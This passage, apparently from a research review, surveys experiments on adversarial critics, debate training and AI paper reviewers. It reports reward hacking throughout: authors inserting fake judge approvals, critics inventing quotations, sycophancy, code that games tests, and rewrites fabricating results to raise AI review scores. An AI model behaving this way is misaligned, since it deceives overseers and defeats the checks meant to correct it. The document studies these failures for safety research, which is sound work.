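Developers can also search for a critic's failures instead of waiting for the author to find them. Bukharin and colleagues did this in adversarial training experiments published in April 2025. They used a second reward model to label about 1,000 of the exploits they had found as bad, added these to the critic's training data and retrained it from scratch.

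After two rounds, the search no longer found outputs that fooled the critic. Other models judged that authors trained against the repaired critic kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as authors trained against an ordinary one. In a separate experiment that used a large reward model as the gold measure, the author's peak score improved only slightly, and the main benefit was that reward hacking started later and did less damage. Using more than about 1,000 examples made the author's results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar. The whole process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

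A failed search shows only that the critic can withstand that search, and this one could not find errors that both reward models shared.

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) kept the reward model frozen and trained a second critic, the *auditor*, to detect responses that exploited it. The auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response earned its score without exploitation. They trained the auditor together with an adversarial model whose task was to evade it. They then froze the auditor and trained a new author, reducing its reward whenever the auditor's estimate was low.

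The experiments tested the method on *sycophancy* (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), padding, and programs that pass their tests without solving the task. The table shows some of the results for an author based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Reward | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Programs that game tests | Programs that pass held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting author) | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
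| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the adversary's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Frozen reward model with auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor removed most of the sycophancy that ordinary training had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness, and did better than retraining the reward model on the same adversarial outputs. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to the auditor checking responses throughout training, whereas a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that an author can learn to get around. But the auditor is also frozen during that training, so an author could in principle learn to get around it too. Its access to the reward model's activations may better explain its advantage. When genuine and exploitative responses had similarly high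 scores, the auditor separated them better than GPT-4 did from the text alone.

They also varied the source of the auditor's labels. Their usual method treated responses that people had preferred as genuine and identified exploitative ones with a formula based on the reward model's scores and activations. With these labels, the auditor had an average AUC of 0.82. The AUC was 0.80 when task-specific measures confirmed the exploitative examples instead, and 0.58 when the examples were chosen at random. Labels derived from the critic can therefore be about as useful as labels from an outside measure, at least for exploits as recognizable as sycophancy and padding. A subtle error in a proof may not show up in the critic's activations.

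### A critic that moves too fast

Retraining the critic creates its own problem because it changes the author's reward each time. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, with a model that accompanies a live melody with chords. When they rewarded the model for harmony, it exploited the reward by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any tune.

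They added a critic that estimates the probability, D, that a chord sequence comes from a collection of existing songs rather than from the model. The model receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D). Nobody has to label the sequences by hand, since the developer knows where each one came from. The setup comes from *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), an older method for producing realistic images in which a generator and a critic train against each other.

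Experience with GANs suggests two ways that such training can fail. If the critic changes often, a sequence that earned a high reward may soon earn a low one, so the author's objective keeps changing. If the critic improves too quickly, it recognizes all of the author's outputs as artificial and gives the better ones almost no extra reward. For example, suppose the reward is −log(1 − D), where D is the critic's estimated probability that an output is real. Raising D from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the reward by 0.22, but raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 increases the reward by only 0.009, too little to guide training.

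Wu and colleagues limited both problems by updating the critic less often than the author. During the author's first 200 updates, they updated the critic once for every five author updates. After that, they updated it only when the author had caught up, meaning that its average realism reward over the last three updates exceeded 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63. Over 1,000 author updates, they updated the critic only 67 times, 40 of them in the first 200.

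On melodies held out from training, the extra critic raised a diversity score from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the original songs. Harmony also improved slightly, from 0.476 to 0.497. Twelve experienced musicians rated the system as significantly quicker to adapt than an earlier one trained without the extra critic, and felt more in control when playing with it. But the critic did not stop every exploit. When Wu and colleagues removed a set of fixed rules from the reward, the model began producing sequences that were not valid chords.

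These comparisons test the extra critic as a whole and do not isolate the effect of the update schedule. Beigi and colleagues used almost the same schedule for their auditor and varied its settings. With their normal setting of one auditor update for every five adversary updates, 18.4% of the final author's programs gamed their tests. The share was 24.1% with one auditor update for every three adversary updates, and 22.2% with one for every ten. It was 25.5% when they skipped the opening phase of regular updates.

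A realism critic would be less useful for proofs. It would reward a wrong proof that resembled published ones and penalize a correct proof in an unusual style.

### Four possible outcomes

Author and critic may *converge on quality*, so that the author can win the critic's approval only by doing better work. Kirchner and colleagues came closest to this with mid-sized critics, which became harder to fool while the helpful author solved more problems. But the answer key determined part of that author's reward as well as the critic's labels. Authors trained for approval alone collapsed repeatedly before the critics became robust, so a developer would have had to stop each round before the author collapsed, which is difficult without an answer key.

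The author and critic may also *cycle between old exploits*. Suppose an author can use two exploits and the critic trains only on the latest outputs. When the critic learns to reject one exploit, the author switches to the other. The critic then learns to reject that one but forgets the first, so the author can switch back. The usual precaution is to keep old examples in the training data, as Kirchner and colleagues did. When Beigi and colleagues cut their store of past exploits from 1,000 to 250, the share of programs that gamed their tests rose from 18.4% to 25.0%. Doubling the store to 2,000 made almost no difference. The increase with the smaller store is consistent with forgetting, but a smaller store also contains less varied examples, which could explain the increase too.

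A lack of progress from round to round can have other causes. When Kirchner and colleagues used an alternative reward, their sneaky author needed fewer steps to fool the critic in round 3 than in round 1, and the number rose only from round 5 onward. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky authors had developed different styles, which let the critic tell them apart without learning to recognize errors.

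*One side may overpower the other*. Wu and colleagues designed their schedule to keep the critic from overpowering the author, and Kirchner and colleagues' smallest critic may have been too weak to judge its author at all. Developers can usually notice this because learning stalls or the outputs get visibly worse.

*Agreement on a shared error*, which Wang and colleagues warn of, would be much harder to notice because approval would be high and stable and the critic would find few faults, just as if the work were good. An answer key prevents agreement on wrong answers, though not on faulty reasoning. DeepSeek's automated labeling is more exposed because it marks work as correct when the critic consistently misses the error. None of these experiments has directly shown a loop settling on a shared error. NVIDIA's olympiad critics did agree on a mistake, but nothing shows that retraining caused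 the agreement.

How long the critic kept changing limits which of these outcomes each experiment could have revealed.

| Experiment | Source of labels | How long the critic kept changing |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Answer key | At least five rounds, with thousands of author steps in each |
| Shao and colleagues | Experts, then the critic and meta-verifier | Several rounds, the last two without human labels |
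| Bukharin and colleagues | A second reward model | Two rounds |
| Beigi and colleagues | Human preferences and the reward model | Until the final author's training began |
| Wu and colleagues | Existing songs and the model's own output | 67 updates |

Only Kirchner and colleagues report enough separate rounds, with an independent measure of correctness, to distinguish steady progress from cycling, but their results don't show whether the critics that held up for 8,000 steps would have held up for 80,000. Two rounds of automated labelling are too few to show whether DeepSeek's critic would drift if it kept training on its own labels. To find out, experts would need to mark a random sample of the accepted proofs after every round, including those in which the critic reported no faults.

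## Experiments that train a critic to oppose the author before a fixed judge

A developer can also keep the judge fixed and train another model, the critic, to argue against the author, so that the judge reads each piece of work alongside an objection to it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as such a training method. In a simple version without recursion, the critic argues that the author's answer is wrong, and a weaker, frozen judge rates its approval of the answer as a number r between 0 and 1. The author's reward is r and the critic's is 1 − r.

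Suppose the judge alone would accept a certain wrong answer 80% of the time, and a good objection lowers this to 20%. The objection lowers the author's expected reward by 0.6 and raises the critic's by the same amount, so the author has less reason to write such answers, without anyone having to label them. But the critic gets just as much reward for persuading the judge to reject a correct answer, so training could replace an author that exploits the judge with a critic that does.

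Earlier experiments used a simpler game. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) assigned each debater one of two answers to a QuALITY reading question. The judge could not see the story, but the debaters could show the judge verified quotations (Michael, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, talk). Training the debaters made the judge more accurate, which a 2023 attempt had not clearly achieved. But a debater assigned the wrong answer had to defend it, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches an author to give right answers.

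### The Google DeepMind experiment

Zachary Kenton, Lili Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied that question in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers. One model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both author and critic, using the same weights but different prompts. In each role it could reason privately before writing the text the judge would see.

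The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The author started slightly below that level and soon passed it. The judge voted eight times on each debate to make the reward less noisy. If six votes favoured the author, the author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same author. In one, the baseline, the judge read the solution without any critique. In the other, an answer key replaced the judge, which gave an approximate ceiling on what training could achieve. The baseline and debate runs used the key only to measure accuracy.

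| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The headline result is the share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that debate closed:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%.

This share is much less certain than it looks. It would be under a quarter if debate's true peak were 73.7%, the lower end of its 95% interval, and about two thirds if the ceiling were 75.9%, the lower end of its own interval. The ceiling comes from one run, the baseline from three and the debate figure from four. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent.

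They consider what happened after the peak more important. Baseline accuracy fell, while accuracy under debate stayed near its highest level for the rest of training. A developer with no answer key to show when to stop training may benefit more from avoiding that fall than from two extra points of peak accuracy.

### How the author exploited an unopposed judge

In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while both accuracy and the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) declined. The author had started adding commentary to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time when the run was 30% complete, and almost always by the 60% mark. The author also adopted an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and declared some problems flawed.

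The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Since the judge's weights never changed, the author's new way of writing must have caused this.

In one example of the exploit from late in training, the author followed a wrong answer with invented approvals from the critic and the judge, including the words "Easy win", and the real judge accepted it. In the problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, a colleague knows only that letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The author argued that any subset of letters 1 to 7 could remain and answered 2⁷, or 128. This assumed that letter 9 would always be typed first after lunch, but it might already be finished or might arrive at any point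 in the afternoon. For each set of k letters remaining from the first seven, there are k + 2 possible orders, which gives 704 in total.

Exploitation began sooner when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. Gains in the judge's reward also carried over to new problems better than gains in the answer-key reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a single trick can fool the judge on many problems, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each problem. Yue and Vance's results on factual questions are consistent with this.

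Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the author exploited it faster. When the author had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell more sharply.

### What kept the contest stable

With a trained critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer. The author did not develop the impersonation habit, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps the author had skipped or not justified, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real, but these objections seldom won a majority of the votes.

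Some critiques worked as intended. On one problem, the author had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers and answered about 15.86, but the true minimum is about 15.97. The author had found a bound on the numbers and assumed they could reach it. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that they could not, and the judge rejected the answer.

The critic's prompt had little lasting effect. The default prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training. By the end, it rarely conceded and behaved just like a critic prompted to attack. Similarly, an author prompted to write convincing wrong answers complied at first, but later ignored the prompt and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because a model that had learned to mislead during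 training might be harder to correct.

The reward mattered more than the prompt, but debate stayed stable only under certain conditions. The most important was a limit on the length of critiques. Kenton and colleagues set it at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized the critic for exceeding it. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every debate because the judge was biased towards long text. Accuracy then collapsed, as Jonah Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team report in a blog post about the study. They think that critics trained through debate with current models will exploit the judge by default. A length limit that prevents this may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

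The team also cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's and used only half of each batch to train the author's solutions, so at each step those solutions had roughly an eighth as much influence on the weights as in the baseline. This slower training could account for some of the delay in exploitation. A baseline run at the lower rate would help to separate its effect from that of debate. Slower training might have contributed to the slightly higher peak in accuracy under debate, but it would not obviously explain why accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through and then stayed there.

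Finally, the critic had to learn along with the author. In preliminary runs, debates with frozen critics did no better than the baseline and sometimes did worse. This makes sense because a frozen critic and a frozen judge together are just another fixed grader, which the author can learn to exploit. Allowing draws did not help either.

### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The weakened judge could rarely solve the problems itself, and an unopposed author exploited it much sooner. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the judge's MCC, and letting the author reply to the critique before the verdict slowed it further. With this rebuttal, the author became almost as accurate as it did with the standard judge and a critique alone. In preliminary runs, rebuttals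 did not help the standard judge.

The weakened judge with rebuttals started with a lower MCC than the standard judge with critiques alone, but its MCC fell at a similar rate. The researchers suggest that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than how good it is at the start.

These runs also help with the learning-rate problem, because if the critique-only and rebuttal versions both used the reduced rate, that rate cannot explain the difference between their results. The versions still differ in a smaller way, since the author's first answer received a third of the training in the rebuttal version and half in the critique-only version.

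The arguments got worse. Without rebuttals, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the author's solution or falsely claiming that the author had misread the problem, and it emphasized its claims with bold type and capitals. Its valid objections were almost all about copying mistakes. The weakened judge was easily swayed. When the author could reply, it also used capitals and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal.

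Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team argue that a lying critic is acceptable in principle, because the developer keeps only the author's first answer from the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who has to argue one side whether or not it is right. But they say the critic fell short of this ideal, and that its attempts to exploit the judge are perhaps the study's most pressing limitation.

Because the author and the critic share weights, the developer deploys the same model that learned to fabricate quotations. Accuracy on mathematics problems would not show whether that habit affects its other work.

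### Persuading the judge of the truth

The critic might argue more honestly if it were rewarded for being right. Kenton and colleagues tested this by freezing the author and using the answer key to train the critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

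The critic could therefore learn to recognize wrong answers more easily than to convince the judge. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic classified answers better than the judge, but that advantage is of limited use if the judge doesn't act on it. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have been too hard to persuade.

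The scoring rule may also have made persuasion harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, regardless of the reasoning. An author can make a mistake and still reach the right number, so showing the judge a mistake doesn't prove the answer wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself. On tasks where any serious error makes the work wrong, such as proofs, pointing out the error could be enough, unless the argument is so obfuscated that nobody can find it.

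### Testing for cycles

The win rate can hold steady before training has settled, because the author and critic might be improving at the same pace or cycling through old strategies. To check for this in a run with a 100-word limit, Kenton and colleagues matched saved copies of the author and critic against each other. Each copy faced opponents saved at the same point in training, 5% of the run earlier, and 5% of the run later.

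Later copies of the author won more often against the same critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and later copies of the critic did better against the same author until about 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently, and there was no clear cycling.

This is good evidence against a slow cycle in which each new strategy beats the one before it, as in rock-paper-scissors, because later copies would have kept winning. The test could have missed a cycle that repeated within 5% of the run. It also doesn't measure the quality of the strategies the players settled on. A critic that stops improving a quarter of the way through training may have run out of useful objections, or it may be quibbling because that earns enough reward.

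### Experiments with different results

Debate training has not always protected the judge. Kenton and colleagues compare their study with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who used an open Qwen3 model as both author and critic in a similar game. The author became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

These results can occur together because the author learns from differences in reward between solutions. Suppose a critic is so persuasive that the judge accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn six times as much on average, so training favours them. If the critic won every debate, all solutions would earn the same and the author would learn nothing.

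Kenton and colleagues think the difficulty of the problems was an important difference. The Qwen3 model could already solve most of the problems that Wells and colleagues used, which is probably why they restricted how long it could reason. An author that is usually right also gives a critic fewer real errors to find. If 90 of 100 solutions are correct, an honest critic can win only 10 debates, and most of the reward it could earn would come from attacking correct work. The DeepMind author got at least a quarter of the held-out problems wrong throughout training.

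In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) used selection in place of training.

1. For each question, the author wrote 50 solutions and the critic wrote 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge read each pair and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.
3. The researchers calculated each solution's expected score against a typical critique, and against the most damaging of several critiques.
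4. They then calculated how often the author would be right if it submitted the highest-scoring of n solutions.

Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on programming problems but raised it by about 20 points on abstract puzzles. Adding a typical critique prevented the decline on programming problems. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a typical one made almost no difference to accuracy on programming problems, puzzles or formal proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

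A follow-up comment on the post suggests one reason. Extra critiques helped considerably when the researchers averaged the judge's scores over them, but much less when the researchers searched them for the most damaging one. Critics may therefore help partly by making the score less noisy.

Results on individual programming questions were mixed. In five of the ten, a stronger critic helped because it could find an input on which the program failed. One such program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps that a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. A weak critique calculated an average of 6 for two points joined to a centre, which matched the formula, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. A strong critique calculated 4 for the same case, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. The program was wrong, but so were both critiques. The correct average is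 5 (one step to reach the first point, one to return to the centre and an average of three more to reach the other point), so the judge reached the right verdict because of a miscalculation.

| Study | Tasks | How the critic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Hard competition mathematics | Trained with the author, critiques limited to 150 words or fewer | Accuracy and the judge's MCC held up |
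| Wells and colleagues | Easier competition mathematics | Trained with the author | Accuracy rose, but the critic exploited the judge |
| Gould and colleagues | Programs, puzzles and formal proofs | Selection among up to ten critiques | Having a critic helped, but strengthening it added almost nothing |

The DeepMind team found frozen critics useless, while Gould and colleagues found them nearly as good as optimized ones. These findings are easier to reconcile given how differently the two teams put pressure on the author. Gould and colleagues chose among at most 20 existing solutions, which gives the author little opportunity to get around a fixed critic. The DeepMind team trained the author, and training lets it discover arguments that it would almost never have written before and use them on every problem. Gould and colleagues note that their method cannot reveal such general exploits.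 They also used only 28 questions in the main experiments, because generating the debates for one cost about $500, and they do not rule out that a stronger critic would help on harder questions.

### Beyond mathematics and model judges

The DeepMind results are encouraging because they come from full training of a capable model on problems it had not already mastered, and because accuracy remained high without anyone using the answer key to decide when to stop training. But the problems all had a single correct answer, which the judge could sometimes work out for itself. In an essay or a research plan, the critic can raise objections that can't be settled by calculation, so bluffing might work better. The judge also came from the same model family as the author and critic, and a human overseeing a far more capable model might fail in other ways.

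Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric affects human judges. They had 369 people read debates between language models about who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, one side used a technique such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The technique moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

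No technique had a statistically significant effect on its own. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language models, so the average effect across all manipulated debates may be smaller. Still, they wrote the manipulations by following instructions, while a critic in training would have thousands of attempts to find what works best on its judge.

Debate also relies on both players trying to win. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and colleagues point out that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. The opposed rewards discourage this during training if the models do not start out colluding.

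The team plans to try debate on tasks without clear answers, and suggests training small models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a proxy for ground truth. The fake refusals that won full marks from a much larger gold judge show the risk in this plan. A critic that learns to exploit a judge's preference for confident or lengthy objections could also mislead the larger judge if that judge reads the critiques. Having the larger judge score only the author's first answer would prevent this, but both judges could still miss the same errors in the answer.

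## Tests of automated paper reviewers

Research papers are harder to judge than the word problems and puzzles in most of these experiments, but conferences have already begun to use language models to help review them, mainly because they receive so many submissions. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) grew from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

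### What an automated reviewer reads and writes

The simplest automated reviewer is a single prompt. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave a model a paper's PDF and asked it to consider technical quality, clarity, significance, originality, reproducibility, limitations and citations. The model then filled in the review form of another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The form has a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and a rating from 1 to 10, where 4 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. The procedure does not check whether the authors ran the experiments they report.

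Larger systems divide the work of reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the one that reviewed papers for AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

1. Software converts the PDF to text, and the model receives both versions.
2. The model looks for faults in five separate passes, which cover the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It can run code to check the evaluations and the mathematics, and search the web for related work.
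3. It drafts a review, checks the draft for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revises it.

The AAAI-26 system gave no scores. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) made accept-or-reject decisions by averaging the overall scores of three OpenAI models and applying a cut-off. It used 200 ICLR 2025 submissions to set two alternative cut-offs. One reproduced the conference's acceptance rate. The other was the lowest score for which papers with that score or higher had at least a 50% chance of human acceptance.

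Developers can't use the cut-off for human ratings, because models give higher ratings. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, the average rating was 7.3 from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.3 from human reviewers. The models had been instructed to keep extremely high standards.

### Agreement with human reviewers

One way to validate an automated reviewer is to correlate its scores with human scores. Baumann and colleagues did this for 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers.

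| Reviewers compared | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.1 and a human | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a human | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

The models' overall correlation with humans was 0.15, about the same as the correlation between two humans, which was only 0.18 even across all ICLR 2026 papers. The paper describes the models' correlation as weak, but if a human score is a shared opinion plus independent noise, a reviewer that knew the shared opinion exactly would still correlate at only √0.18, or about 0.42, with any one human. On this small sample, GPT-5.1 predicted a human's score at least as well as another human did.

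Another test is whether scores predict the conference's decisions. A commercial detector classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. On the 8,015 papers with both human and AI reviews, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.82, against 0.71 for the average AI score. Part of this gap probably arises because most papers had more human reviews to average. On papers with at least two of each, the AUCs were 0.80 and 0.75. The people making the decisions also saw both kinds of review, so the AUC partly measures how much weight they gave each kind. People who submitted AI-written reviews may also have chosen the scores themselves.

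Baumann and colleagues are more concerned that AI reviews are too alike. They converted each review into a numerical representation of its language and content, then measured the similarity between reviews of the same paper. The average similarity was 0.81 for human reviews and 0.88 for AI reviews. The gap was wider when they compared only the weaknesses and questions (0.66 against 0.84), which suggests that a shared template doesn't fully explain it. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers. The difference was much smaller among the real ICLR reviews, and about half of it disappeared when they compared reviews of similar length. Similar language also doesn't prove that two reviews make the same criticisms.

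### One rewrite of the paper

An automated reviewer's accuracy on ordinary submissions is weak evidence of its accuracy on papers written to please it. Suppose 50 of 100 papers are sound, and that 40 of the sound papers and 10 of the unsound ones are well polished. A reviewer that accepts the polished papers and rejects the rest will be right about 80 of them. If all the authors then use a language model to polish their papers, the same reviewer will accept all 100 and be right about 50. The original test couldn't reveal this weakness because careful authors tended to produce both sound work and polished prose.

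Baumann and colleagues tested how much an author could gain from a single rewrite. A language model received the source text and an AI review of each of the 60 papers, then rewrote the paper to raise its score. It could not run new experiments, and nobody checked its work. The researchers tried two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4), four versions of the instructions and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5), which made 24 combinations. Rewriting a paper cost about $0.25.

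The average rating rose by 0.45 points on the 10-point scale, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. GPT-5.4 was the more effective rewriter with all three reviewers. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which is consistent with earlier evidence that models favour their own writing.

An increase of 0.45 is less than a quarter of the distance between "just below" and "just above" the threshold, so it would mainly affect borderline papers. A conference could raise its cut-off to compensate, but this would penalize authors who had not used the trick. The experiment allowed only one attempt. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that rewording only the abstract could raise AI ratings even though the science was unchanged.

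Most of the edits were stylistic. On average, the rewriter added 52 hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" to each paper and removed 29. It also added 34 emphatic words such as "robust" and removed 23. The papers became more alike. Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least one point and found more confident abstracts and longer accounts of contributions.

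Some rewrites also contained invented results, although the underlying research was the same. One added a set of experiments with made-up accuracy figures, and another added a theorem without a proof. Because both the prose and the reported results changed, the experiment can't show how much of the increase came from each. No independent experts compared the two versions, so some of the increase may have been deserved because the writing was clearer. An automated reviewer that has only the paper's text has little chance of detecting such fabrications.

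### Confident and cautious wording

In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rephrased only the key claims of 100 ICLR 2025 papers to sound cautious, neutral or bold. The sample included 25 rejected papers and 25 from each of the three levels of acceptance. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 scored each version from 0 to 10.

| Wording of key claims | Change with Gemini 2.5 | Change with GPT-5.1 |
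|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.52 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bold | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Cautious wording lowered the score by 0.39 points on average, which the paper presents as a systematic penalty for scientific humility. Bold wording also caused statistically significant losses for both models, although the paper says that bold versions scored about the same as the originals. GPT-5.1 penalized boldness almost as much as caution, and only Gemini penalized caution much more. The rewrites that Baumann and colleagues studied added hedging words and still scored higher, so hedging does not always lower a score, at least when other changes accompany it.

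The same paper warns that AI reviewers give too much weight to conclusions and may accept claims that the evidence doesn't support. It cites other research for this warning, and none of its own four experiments measures the effect of emphasizing a conclusion.

In one of those experiments, the researchers answered the models' reviews with a reply that confidently rejected the criticisms but offered no new evidence. Scores rose by 0.53 points on average, and none fell. An author that can reply to its reviewer may therefore gain more from insisting that it is right than from bold wording in the paper.

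Jiang and colleagues found that AI reviewers often accepted fabricated papers, sometimes after flagging integrity problems.

### What conference trials found

The first argument for automated review is speed. The AAAI-26 system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 each. Every paper in the main track's full review phase received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews.

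Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior committee members who oversee decisions, and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2), followed by raising points that respondents had not considered (0.61). They also thought AI reviews emphasized minor issues more and contained more technical errors of their own. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and significance.

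Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% agreed the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, but 49% agreed it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Participation was voluntary, and authors were more favourable than reviewers and committee members. Survey respondents can also mistake a convincing false criticism for a useful one.

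A test with planted errors avoids that problem. Biswas and colleagues had a language model insert 783 faults into published papers, and a judge model checked whether each review identified the fault. The AAAI-26 system found 64% of them, and a single prompt found 43%. The system did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). The test did not measure how often the system criticized something that was right.

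Human reviewers miss many errors too. Kim and colleagues cite a conference experiment in which one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw.

Google offered its error-finding tool to authors before they submitted to ICML 2026 and to the Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC). *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool reviewed more than 4,700 papers. The tool divides a paper into sections, spends more computation on the difficult ones and uses web searches to check its criticisms. Among authors who answered a survey, 35% at ICML and 12% at STOC said it had found a significant gap in their theory, meaning one that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, 31% ran new experiments in response.

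The system also found 26 of 29 known errors in equations and proofs from 26 published papers, while a single call to the same model found 16. But Google was evaluating its own product and reported no false-alarm rate. Only 56% of the STOC respondents and 65% of the ICML respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual, although more than 90% of each group found it mostly or very helpful. An author who knows the paper well can quickly discard a false criticism, so a tool that is often wrong can still be useful.

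Consistency is a weaker argument for AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues cite conference experiments suggesting that about half of accepted papers would have received a different decision from other human reviewers. The two AI reviewers in their study agreed with each other much more than human reviewers did. But this agreement may come from shared biases, and if similar AI reviewers judge every paper, an author who finds one weakness can exploit it everywhere. Human errors vary more, so averaging several reviews removes some of them.

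### Help for people who still decide

Randomized trials give better evidence about AI assistance than surveys do. In a trial at ICLR 2025, which Kim and colleagues summarize, an AI system gave reviewers feedback on their draft reviews. Of the reviewers who received it, 27% revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and blinded evaluators judged them more informative.

At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models. The other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews, but not to evaluate the work. The policies led to almost identical acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) and average scores. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer and got slightly higher ratings from the senior reviewers who oversaw them.

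This suggests that limited assistance does little harm, but many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one prohibited use. The groups therefore differed less than intended, which could hide an effect. A conference that allows models only for polishing also can't assume that reviewers make all the judgments themselves.

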